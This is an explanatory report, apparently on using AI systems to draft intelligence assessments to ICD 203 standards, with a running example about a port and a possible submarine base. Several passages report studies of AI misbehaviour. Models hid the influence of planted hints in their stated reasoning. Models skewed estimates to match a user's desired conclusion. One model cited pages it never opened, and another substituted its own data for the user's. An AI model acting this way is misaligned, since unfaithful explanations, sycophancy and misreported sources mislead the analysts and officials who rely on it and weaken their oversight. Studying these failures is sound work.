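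All these studies measured only AI text, so they cannot show whether a human analyst would do better. Human analysts also make this kind of error, as they did in the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

### From one statement to a whole report

Even a low error rate for single statements can leave few reports free of errors. If each statement is correctly sourced with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* are correct is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For the port report, with 40 statements:

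- at *p* = 0.95, all 40 are correct about 13% of the time
- at *p* = 0.99, all 40 are correct about 67% of the time.

Independence means that an error in one statement does not change the chance of an error in another, but real errors tend to cluster. If the model misreads the dredging contract and six statements cite it, all six may be wrong. The calculation also gives every statement the same chance of being wrong, although a sentence that combines three documents is more likely to be wrong than one that repeats a date.

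At *p* = 0.95 the average report contains two errors, and clustering changes only how those errors are spread across reports. In the most extreme case, 95% of reports would be entirely correct and every statement in the other 5% would be wrong. In realistic cases, the share of entirely correct reports lies somewhere between the 13% above and 95%.

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides data on checking AI-written claims against their sources, in a setting fairly close to an intelligence agency's. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos on 30 companies, using a fixed set of official documents and no web search. Each memo had 900 to 1,200 words plus a table. Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked them against the same documents, labelling a claim "refuted" only if the documents directly contradicted it.

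The table compares the share of memos with at least one refuted claim with the share that independence would predict from each agent's averages.

| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with an error, if independent | Memos with an error, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 37% |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41% |

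Codex's errors clustered most. Fewer of its memos had an error, but those that did had three on average, about twice as many as the other agents' faulty memos. One reason is that Codex repeated errors within a memo. In a memo on Home Depot, it wrote in three separate sections that the company had not disclosed a sales figure, although the figure was in the company's earnings release. The simple formula was fairly accurate for the other three agents.

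These rates probably understate the problem for an intelligence report. The software could neither confirm nor refute another 5% to 11% of claims, and under ICD 206 a statement fails if its source doesn't support it, even if nothing contradicts it. If all of those claims counted as unsupported, the failure rate would be 7% to 12%, above the 5% in the port example. But some may be correct claims that the software could not match to a document.

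### Remedies and their measured effect

Checking that a cited document exists is the easiest fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their own citations. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. An agency's program can be stricter. It has a record of every document it retrieved and can reject any citation not in that record, so an invented document number should never reach a reader.

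Linking each sentence to an exact passage makes the next check much quicker. If the model has to quote the passage word for word, software can confirm that the quotation is genuine, and a person can compare two sentences without searching a long document. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with medical claims. Few quotations gave no support at all, but the models did much less well at supporting their claims in full. Some sentences added something that was not in the quotation. In the port example, the quotation might confirm that the authority ordered the dredging, while the sentence adds that the navy paid for it.

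Developers can also change the source material or instructions they give the model. Hirsch and colleagues replaced AI-Q's notes with the original extracts, and in a separate test told the component that assembles the report not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of statements with adequate citations from about 65% to about 70% without lowering report quality. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the true gain could be smaller.

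In an automatic support check, a second AI model compares each sentence with its source. If the check caught four out of five faulty statements and introduced no new errors, it would raise *p* in the port report from 0.95 to 0.99, and the chance of a fully correct report from 13% to 67%.

It is unclear whether current checkers are that good. The checker Hirsch and colleagues used agreed with human reviewers on 76% of 50 sampled sentences. In the investment study, reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 claims that the checker had marked as refuted, so it raised few false alarms. Missed errors matter more here. Luo and colleagues describe an audit of claims marked as verified, but their paper has blanks where the results should be.

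A log of what the model opened would help analysts find errors that they can't find by comparing sentences. Singha Roy and colleagues found that one model, GPT Luna 5.6, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Agencies have a reason to keep such a log because ICD 505 requires tracing data from inputs to outputs. The log should also record searches that found nothing and files that the program could not open, so that an analyst can look for the missing document about the mooring equipment.

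ODNI already has a format for recording citations so that software can read them. One of its purposes is to show how often analysts use each collector's information, which helps officials decide where to spend money. AI drafts could distort those counts by adding citations that the analysis doesn't rely on, which would make a weak source look valuable to the people who decide whether to keep funding it.

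## Stating likelihood and confidence

An AI draft on the port could cite all 40 statements correctly and still mislead readers about how likely a submarine base is. To meet ICD 203's second tradecraft standard, the draft must state how likely the base is and how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgment. A language model can easily write in these terms, but it is much harder to check whether the events it calls "very likely" happen as often as the term implies.

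### The likelihood scale

ODNI gives analysts seven terms, each with a range of probabilities, and a second set of terms for the same ranges:

| Probability | Term | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable, probably |
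| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A product should use terms from only one set. If it mixes them, it must include a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. "Possible", "may" and "could" are not on the scale. A judgment that the navy "could" base submarines at the port gives no probability, and almost nothing that happens there would prove it wrong.

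Products that use a confidence level, such as "high confidence", must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood term. Suppose the draft on the port breaks this rule:

"We have high confidence that the navy will probably base submarines at the port within a year."

Readers cannot tell whether "high confidence" describes the evidence or pushes "probably" closer to certainty. A correct version would be:

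"The navy will probably base submarines at the port within a year. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. Satellite images confirm the dredging, but a port employee is our only source for the order behind it, and we have no reporting from inside the navy."

In the rewrite, "probably" gives the chance of the event, 55% to 80%, and the other sentences describe the basis for that estimate. The rewrite also lowers the confidence level because the evidence does not justify "high". Software could satisfy the rule by splitting the original sentence in two and still overstate the confidence.

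### What a confidence level means

The same likelihood can be stated with high or low confidence. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a port might also put the chance that it has a submarine base at 50%, but with low confidence, because one new report could change the estimate.

Under ICD 203, an analyst's confidence may rest on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. A National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI (2024) reports that most agencies used these three levels but, without shared definitions, disagreed on the criteria. All of them put source quality first, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the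 question or the chance of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most products.

The problem predates ICD 203. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq was one of several that stated confidence levels without explaining them. Senior officials ordered the separation of likelihood from confidence in some products in 2013, and ICD 203 extended it in 2015, but the confusion persisted. One reason, the paper suggests, is that the two measures are distinct but not independent. It gives an example of a nonsensical judgment, in which an analyst writes that one country "almost certainly" will invade another and then states low confidence. An analyst with so little basis for the judgment could not justify near certainty.

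The paper covers information up to April 2019, and agencies may have improved their practice since. The paper set out four options for confidence levels: better guidance, a more rigorous construct, a replacement, or no change. The choice is more pressing when an AI system writes the reports. If its developers give it past reports as examples, it could learn to write "moderate confidence" whatever the evidence, because that is the usual phrase.

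### What could stand in for the analyst's confidence

If no analyst has formed a view, an agency that wants a confidence level has four main alternative sources to consider.

**Token probabilities.** Tokens are the pieces of text that a model predicts one at a time. If a program asks whether the navy will base submarines at the port and allows only "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" could serve as a measure of certainty. This works less well for ordinary prose, where a model can express one conclusion in many ways. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simple measure can count uncertainty about wording as doubt about the answer. A model split between "base submarines" and "station submarines" will look uncertain, although the two phrases mean the same thing.

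Later training can also distort token probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well after initial training on text, but less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers.

The program can prompt the model to state its confidence in an answer. This takes little computation and works with any model, but the stated confidence is itself generated text. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that stated confidence is less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. In one study it cites, stated confidence was almost always near the maximum, whether or not the answer was right.

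**Agreement across repeated runs.** The program can put the same question to the model 20 times and count how often it reaches the same conclusion. Disagreement is a useful warning that the conclusion may be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. But agreement can reflect a shared error. When they asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though the correct answer is 1.

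Using different models does not necessarily solve this. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with a bookmaker over 104 matches and found that the models made similar predictions and did not beat the betting market. Twenty runs on the port would also share the same documents, so they could all agree on a conclusion that a missing file contradicts.

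A program could score the evidence by adding points for independent sources, good access and recent information, and subtracting points for signs of deception. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried something similar by hand in 1976. According to the paper that ODNI released, the agency used percentages for the probability that a judgment was valid and letters for the analyst's confidence in the source material, then dropped the trial. An automatic score would depend on the weights its designers chose and on the accuracy of the source descriptions.

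Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated runs mainly show how strongly a model favors an answer. None of them reliably distinguishes a 50% estimate for a fair coin toss from a 50% estimate by an analyst who knows nothing about the question. An evidence score is closer to what ICD 203 means by confidence, but it leaves out the logic of the argument and any understanding of the topic. An agency could therefore have the program list the strengths and gaps in the evidence, and have an analyst who has read that evidence set the confidence level.

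### Calibration and the Brier score

Likelihood is easier to test than confidence, because events eventually happen or don't. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% probability, about 70 of them should happen.

Suppose the CIA collects 100 judgments that a model called "very likely" and that the program recorded as 87%, near the middle of that term's range. If 70 of the events happen, the model was overconfident and should have used "likely".

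The Brier score penalizes this error. For each judgment, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The mean Brier score is the average over all judgments. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

- Each of the 70 events that happened adds (0.87 − 1)² = 0.0169.
- Each of the 30 that didn't adds (0.87 − 0)² = 0.7569.
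- The mean is (70 × 0.0169 + 30 × 0.7569) / 100 = 0.239.

If the model's estimate had been 70% each time, the mean score would have been (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21. The difference of 0.029 is the square of the 17-point gap between 87% and 70%. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

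Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. If 70 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who said 70% for every event is perfectly calibrated but has not helped an official tell which events would happen. The Brier score rewards this ability, called discrimination, as well as calibration. The score also depends on the questions, since events that almost always or almost never happen are easier to predict, so scores from different sets of questions are a poor basis for comparison. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on any set.

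### How well human analysts do

The best public evidence on intelligence analysts comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts put numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts later judged whether the events had happened.

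The mean Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. The stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by 12.7 percentage points. The analysts were mostly underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened more often than they had said. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their work to managers and skeptical readers.

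The sample left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and forecasts worded too vaguely to turn into a number. Adding the ambiguous cases with partial scores raised the mean to 0.090. Adding the vague forecasts instead, as 50% guesses, raised it to 0.097. The exclusions therefore do not explain the good result.

Analysts often consulted other experts, and managers reviewed the forecasts before release. The score measures that whole process, so an agency should compare it with the score of an AI system and its reviewers together.

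The Canadian analysts did far better than the overconfident political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the research but worried that the comparison was not like for like. That objection affects the ranking of the two groups more than the Canadian result. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), translated verbal terms into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

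No comparable public record exists for the CIA. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that most intelligence organizations do not routinely track the accuracy of their forecasts. An agency that doesn't know how accurate its analysts' forecasts are cannot tell whether an AI system's are better or worse.

### How well AI systems forecast

AI systems have caught up with some of the best human forecasters on public forecasting tests. One such test, ForecastBench, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. An earlier report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, placed GPT-4.5 behind the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, and projected that models would match them in late 2026.

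Several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These questions are closer to the one about the port than the benchmark's other questions are, because they often concern one-off events rather than data series such as share prices.

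The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also says that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

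The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means equal performance and a negative score means the professionals did better:

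| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The results do not prove that the two teams are equal. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus (2026) put the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score at −4.87 to 2.37, a range that includes a modest lead for either team. Individual professionals also did better than the team result suggests. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did in the summer.

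These scores come from specialized systems that search for news, run several models and combine the answers. A single model with a standard prompt does worse. In the spring, Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same basic instructions. The best of them used GPT-5.1, and none reached the top ten. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated in November that general models were about six months behind the specialized systems. If the CIA's report came from a general model with a search tool, the specialized systems' scores probably overstate how well that model would forecast.

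The tests also cover only part of what analysts do. Of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports, about 60% were straightforward forecasts. Another 15% were conditional forecasts, such as what the navy would do if a neighbor protested, and 25% explained events, such as why the port authority ordered the dredging. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the open problems for AI. None of these tests used secret reporting or compared AI systems with intelligence analysts.

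### How well calibrated models are

A system can rank events well by likelihood and still give probabilities that are too high. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that leading models' probabilities on prediction-market questions were higher than the rate at which the events occurred. Models that reasoned at length before answering had larger calibration errors, because the extra reasoning raised their confidence without adding evidence. An analyst should not treat a long chain of reasoning in a draft as a reason to choose a stronger likelihood term.

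Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error, which *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) explains. They group forecasts with similar probabilities and average the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports a test on 265 questions in which the lowest error was 0.128, or about 13 percentage points. The researchers had trained the small open model that achieved it to forecast, which reduced its error from 0.185. Every leading commercial model in the test, including Claude Opus 4.5, had a larger error. A 13-point error can easily move a judgment from "likely" to "very likely".

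Models can also misjudge their own abilities badly. In November 2026, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* reported on a leading model that had estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by saying 50% every time. The ranking was still useful, since about 71% of the time a conjecture the model solved had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve. Solving conjectures is very different from forecasting a navy's plans, but an agency might be able to use a model's ranking of its judgments even when the probabilities are far too high.

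A known bias in forecasts can be partly corrected. Mandel and Barnes reduced the typical gap in the Canadian forecasts from 12.7 to 4.2 points by moving the probabilities further from 50%. An overconfident model's probabilities would need to move closer to 50%. Mandel and Barnes warned other organizations to study their own forecasts before copying this correction, and the same caution applies to an agency that changes its model.

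### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' methods encourage overconfidence. During initial training, a model learns from text in which some facts follow no pattern and appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, unless it learns to say it doesn't know.

Later training could teach it to do that, but most tests give developers no reason to. They award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

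"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalizing errors accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses nine points. At exactly 90% certainty, the expected gain from answering is zero, so the model should answer only above that level.

The argument explains factual errors better than poor forecasts, and training on the Brier score does not reward a forecasting system for overstating its confidence. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments, so the argument also does not mean that an AI draft should often decline to answer. The draft on the port should still state how likely the base is, even if the best estimate is "roughly even chance".

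### Whether models use the words as people do

Even an accurate probability can mislead if the model and the reader use the same word for different probabilities. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people in earlier studies, but their numbers were generally somewhat higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people put at 37%. ICD 203 avoids this problem by leaving out "possible".

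Duan and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they compared the words models used in their answers with how often those answers were correct. They converted the words into numbers using a table of what people take them to mean, and the numbers gave some useful information in seven of eight tests. But with GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, the numbers were worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

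The two studies are compatible because a model can define "very likely" correctly when asked and still use it for the wrong judgments. Putting the ICD 203 table in the model's instructions would settle the definition, but an agency would still have to check how often the events the model calls "very likely" happen.

### Why one report cannot establish calibration

The port report contains only five judgments. Suppose all five say "very likely". For a well-calibrated model, each has an 87% chance of coming true. For the overconfident model in the earlier example, the chance is 70%. If the judgments are independent, the possible results are:

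| Judgments that come true | Well-calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 50% | 17% |
| Four | 37% | 36% |
| Three or fewer | 13% | 47% |

The agency would learn almost nothing from four correct judgments out of five, because both models produce that result about equally often. Even five out of five would be only weak evidence of good calibration, since the overconfident model gets all five right one time in six.

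The standard error, which measures how much an observed share typically differs from the true rate by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* independent judgments with probability *p*. At 87%, it is 15 percentage points for five judgments and about 3 points for 100, so 70 out of 100 is convincing evidence of overconfidence. The 95% confidence interval around that result is about 61% to 79%, which is entirely within the range for "likely".

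About 50 independent judgments would usually be enough to tell a true rate of 87% from one of 70%. It would take several hundred to tell 82% from 78%, which fall on either side of the line between "very likely" and "likely". Judgments from the same report provide less information than the same number of independent judgments, because they share evidence and can be wrong together.

An agency can build a track record for a model faster than for an analyst by giving the model hundreds of test questions. The questions should concern events that have not happened yet, because the model's training data may include the outcomes of past events. The agency then has to wait for the outcomes, and it may be using a different model by then.

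## Separating evidence from judgment and testing alternatives

A reader can understand the port report's probabilities without knowing whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. Four of ICD 203's tradecraft standards address this problem: separating information from judgment, weighing alternatives, arguing clearly and explaining changes from earlier analysis.

### The standards applied to the port report

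Under the third tradecraft standard, readers should be able to tell what the sources reported from what the analysts assumed or concluded. This sentence fails:

"The navy is deepening Berth Six for its submarines."

It runs together a reported fact (the dredging), an assumption (that the extra depth is not for cargo ships) and a judgment (that the navy wants it for submarines). A passing version separates them:

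"A port authority employee saw an order to deepen Berth Six, and satellite images show dredging there. We assume the extra depth is not for cargo ships. We therefore judge that the navy is preparing the berth for submarines. If our assumption is wrong, we can infer little about the navy's plans from the dredging."

The last sentence is there because ODNI wants products to explain what happens to a judgment if an assumption proves incorrect.

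Some judgments look like plain description. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, gives the example of a surveillance team reporting that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. If an AI tool summarizes this by saying the suspect drove "evasively," it has added an interpretation. McMahon wants such a tool to give the facts first, then the interpretation, with a source for what counts as counter-surveillance.

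The fourth standard requires plausible alternatives. A model can appear to comply by adding the opposite of its conclusion:

"Alternatively, the navy may not base submarines at the port."

That gives the reader nothing to weigh. A better version offers a different explanation, its likelihood and a sign to watch for:

"The port authority may instead be deepening the berth for larger cargo ships. We consider this unlikely because the navy has ended merchant traffic there. An order for new cargo cranes would make it more likely."

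Clear argument, the sixth standard, includes internal consistency. A program that drafts in sections could say on page one that the navy will probably base submarines at the port within a year, and on page two that the crew quarters will not open for two years. The draft fails if it leaves the reader to reconcile the two. It passes if it deals with the contrary fact directly:

"The navy will probably base submarines at the port within a year. The crew quarters will not open for two years, but the navy housed crews on a support ship when it opened its last base."

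To meet the seventh standard, the draft must explain why a base that last year's assessment called unlikely is now likely. "This assessment is consistent with our earlier reporting" would be false, and ICD 203 warns against such boilerplate. This version passes:

"Last year we judged a submarine base at the port unlikely. We now judge it likely because the navy has taken over the berth and dredging has begun."

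### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Structured analytic techniques are set procedures that make analysts lay out and test their reasoning. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. ACH has analysts look for evidence that each explanation cannot account for, because people otherwise tend to choose a favorite explanation and collect support for it.

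The analyst first lists the hypotheses, which here are that the navy will base submarines at the port within a year, that the work is for larger cargo ships, and that the navy is staging the work to mislead foreign observers. The analyst then lists the evidence and marks each item as consistent (+) or inconsistent (−) with each hypothesis.

| Evidence | Submarine base | Cargo ships | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
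| Employee saw an order to deepen the berth | + | + | + |
| Satellite images show dredging | + | + | + |
| Navy has ended merchant traffic at the berth | + | − | + |
| Employee says workers are installing submarine charging equipment inside a closed shed | + | − | − |
| Navy has cancelled its order for mooring equipment | − | + | + |

The analyst reads across the rows to see which evidence helps choose between the hypotheses. The first two items fit all three, so the analyst sets them aside, even though they are the best-known facts in the report.

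The analyst reads down the columns to find the hypothesis with the fewest and weakest inconsistencies. The cargo explanation has two, while the submarine base and deception explanations have one each. The charging equipment counts against deception because a navy trying to deceive observers would want them to see it.

Next, the analyst checks how much the result depends on a few pieces of evidence. If the navy is feeding the employee false information, his report about the shed no longer counts against deception. The cancelled order is weaker evidence against a base if the navy has found another supplier. Finally, the analyst reports how all three hypotheses fared and lists future events that would change the result, such as the arrival of a submarine support ship.

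"Roughly even chance" may be easier to defend than "probably" on this evidence. But if the AI program missed the document about the cancelled order, its matrix would contain no evidence against the submarine base hypothesis.

The marks in the matrix are also judgments, and counting them treats strong and weak evidence alike. An analyst reviewing a model's matrix should check the marks against the sources and look for missing hypotheses.

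### Tests of models on structured techniques

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such techniques help models, using 988 cases from scientific papers, company filings, accounts of computer failures and accident investigations, with the conclusions removed. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses and justified them, and an AI judge compared the answers in pairs to rate each model. Hypotheses that an AI system had extracted from the original expert documents were rated the same way and ranked fourth, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Because an AI system extracted them, this was not a direct comparison with human experts.

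In a second round, the models could choose from 12 techniques, including ACH, adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts, and run several in sequence. Kimi K2.5's rating rose by 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by nearly 60. For comparison, the best and worst models had been about 365 points apart. A model's rating in the first round hardly predicted whether the techniques would help it. One problem was "candidate compression", which presumably means that hypotheses dropped out between steps.

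The models chose their own techniques, so the results do not show the effect of ACH alone. The judge also rated the quality of the hypotheses without knowing which were true, although its ranking closely matched one by human experts. An agency should compare drafts its own model writes with and without ACH before requiring it.

Proposing hypotheses is only part of writing a report. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes a test based on the daily work of cyber-intelligence analysts. Models sorted 488 articles by relevance adequately, but did worse when they had to search further and draft a report. None reached a standard acceptable to analysts on complex attribution, which means identifying who was behind an attack. The test included models of the GPT-4 generation, so current ones may do much better.

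In *LLM SATs FTW*, Roberts, a practitioner, describes AI tools he built for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and for checking key assumptions. He found them most valuable to small teams without enough people to apply the techniques rigorously. He regards the tools as an aid to analysts, not a replacement.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A draft can meet all four standards and still give reasons that had little to do with how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out important influences on the answer, even though it looks like a record of the model's reasoning.

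Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. Twelve models with publicly available weights acknowledged the hint's influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Overall, they acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's own view 53.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. An official who reads a finished report sees only the equivalent of the final answer, so reviewers should keep the written reasoning too. The exact rates are uncertain because different ways of classifying the same cases in Young's earlier research gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

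*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) found errors in both directions. Tafveez asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product, then changed one detail and asked again. When the change removed the cost of inspecting, the models usually reversed a decision to skip the inspection, and their answers almost always explained why.

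The models' explanations mentioned other influences less often. In one test, Tafveez told the models to look for a named report instead of offering them scattered background records. This changed 48% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, mentioned a higher probability of problems in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Tafveez chose cases where a change was likely to matter, so the results show that such mismatches happen but not how often.

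Earlier research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models to see whether their answers depended on the individual steps they wrote. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes other studies in which reasoning models were more faithful than other models but "far from perfect".

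### What this means for explaining a judgment

ICD 203 requires a product to explain the basis of a judgment, which is different from how the author arrived at it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the right test of an explanation depends partly on its purpose and on the rules for what it must disclose. An official reading the port report mainly needs to know whether the evidence supports the conclusion. If the cited facts are true and the conclusion follows from them, the argument is sound however the model produced it. Human analysts' stated reasons can also be incomplete.

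The model's real reasons for a judgment still matter because they can affect which evidence the draft leaves out. If the request mentioned submarines several times, the model may have built a good case for a submarine base and never searched for plans to expand cargo traffic. Checking the written argument would not reveal the omission.

Reviewers can test a stated reason by changing the evidence. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) does this with small open models. When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that something is missing, the researchers add the missing fact and ask again. As a control, they add an unrelated sentence instead. Suppose the port draft rejects the cargo explanation because nobody has ordered new cranes. A reviewer could add an invented crane order to a test copy of the files and run the program again. If the likelihood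 the program assigns to the cargo explanation does not change, the missing cranes were probably not the real reason.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test for only about $1 to $2 per investigation, running each edited request 30 times. In one case, a model misread a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 runs. Renaming two variables in the code reduced that to 1 in 30. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none made it easier to predict what an edit would do.

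### Objectivity and agreement with the user

The people who train models often reward answers that users like, which can teach a model to agree with whoever is asking. This tendency, called sycophancy, can skew a model's judgments even though the model has no job to protect.

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether a user's stated goal affects a model's analysis. They gave 14 models artificial data on hospital prices after a merger, built so that the merger had raised prices by about 4.2% on average by the end of the period. One request neutrally asked the models to determine the effect. In another, the user's stated goal was to show that hospitals raised prices, and in a third, to show that they didn't. The data were identical, but many models changed their results to suit the request.

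The models that were most accurate with the neutral request often shifted their estimates most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller price increases when the user wanted to show that there were none. One objection is that "I want to show" invites a model to act as an advocate. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could adjust its presentation without changing its estimate. The same should hold when an official asks the CIA to "show that the navy is preparing a submarine base".

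Training can also bias a model for or against particular countries. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) changed only the foreign actor supporting a policy. Claude Sonnet's ratings were the most sensitive to Chinese and Russian support for a security policy, while Gemini's fell sharply even for an economic one. But a country's identity can be real evidence, for example if its navy has a record of converting commercial ports. A fair test would therefore change the country's name only where it should make no difference.

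A model may also repeat a familiar pattern despite the evidence it was given. Karvonen and colleagues found one that replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to the programming language MATLAB. Their experiments suggested that the model plotted sine waves by default in MATLAB. A model drafting a report on the port could likewise repeat the prevailing view of the navy.

A model's main advantage over a human analyst is that it can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Reviewers can ask it about the port neutrally, then in words that favor each answer, and compare the probabilities it gives. Allen and Peterson also cite research in which algorithmic tools, combined with human expertise, reduced people's biases. However, repeated runs will not reveal a leaning that is present in all of them. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft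 Standards*, an Air Force unit poses the research question of how to verify that models meet ICD 203's standards of objectivity and political independence, which suggests that there is no agreed test.

### The dispute over politicized intelligence

Current and former officials already disagree about whether US intelligence meets those two standards. President Trump and Ratcliffe have vowed to root out what they see as a left-wing tilt, according to Politico's story on the April 2026 speech, which Simple News Channel reposted. On 20 February 2026, Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 analytic products.

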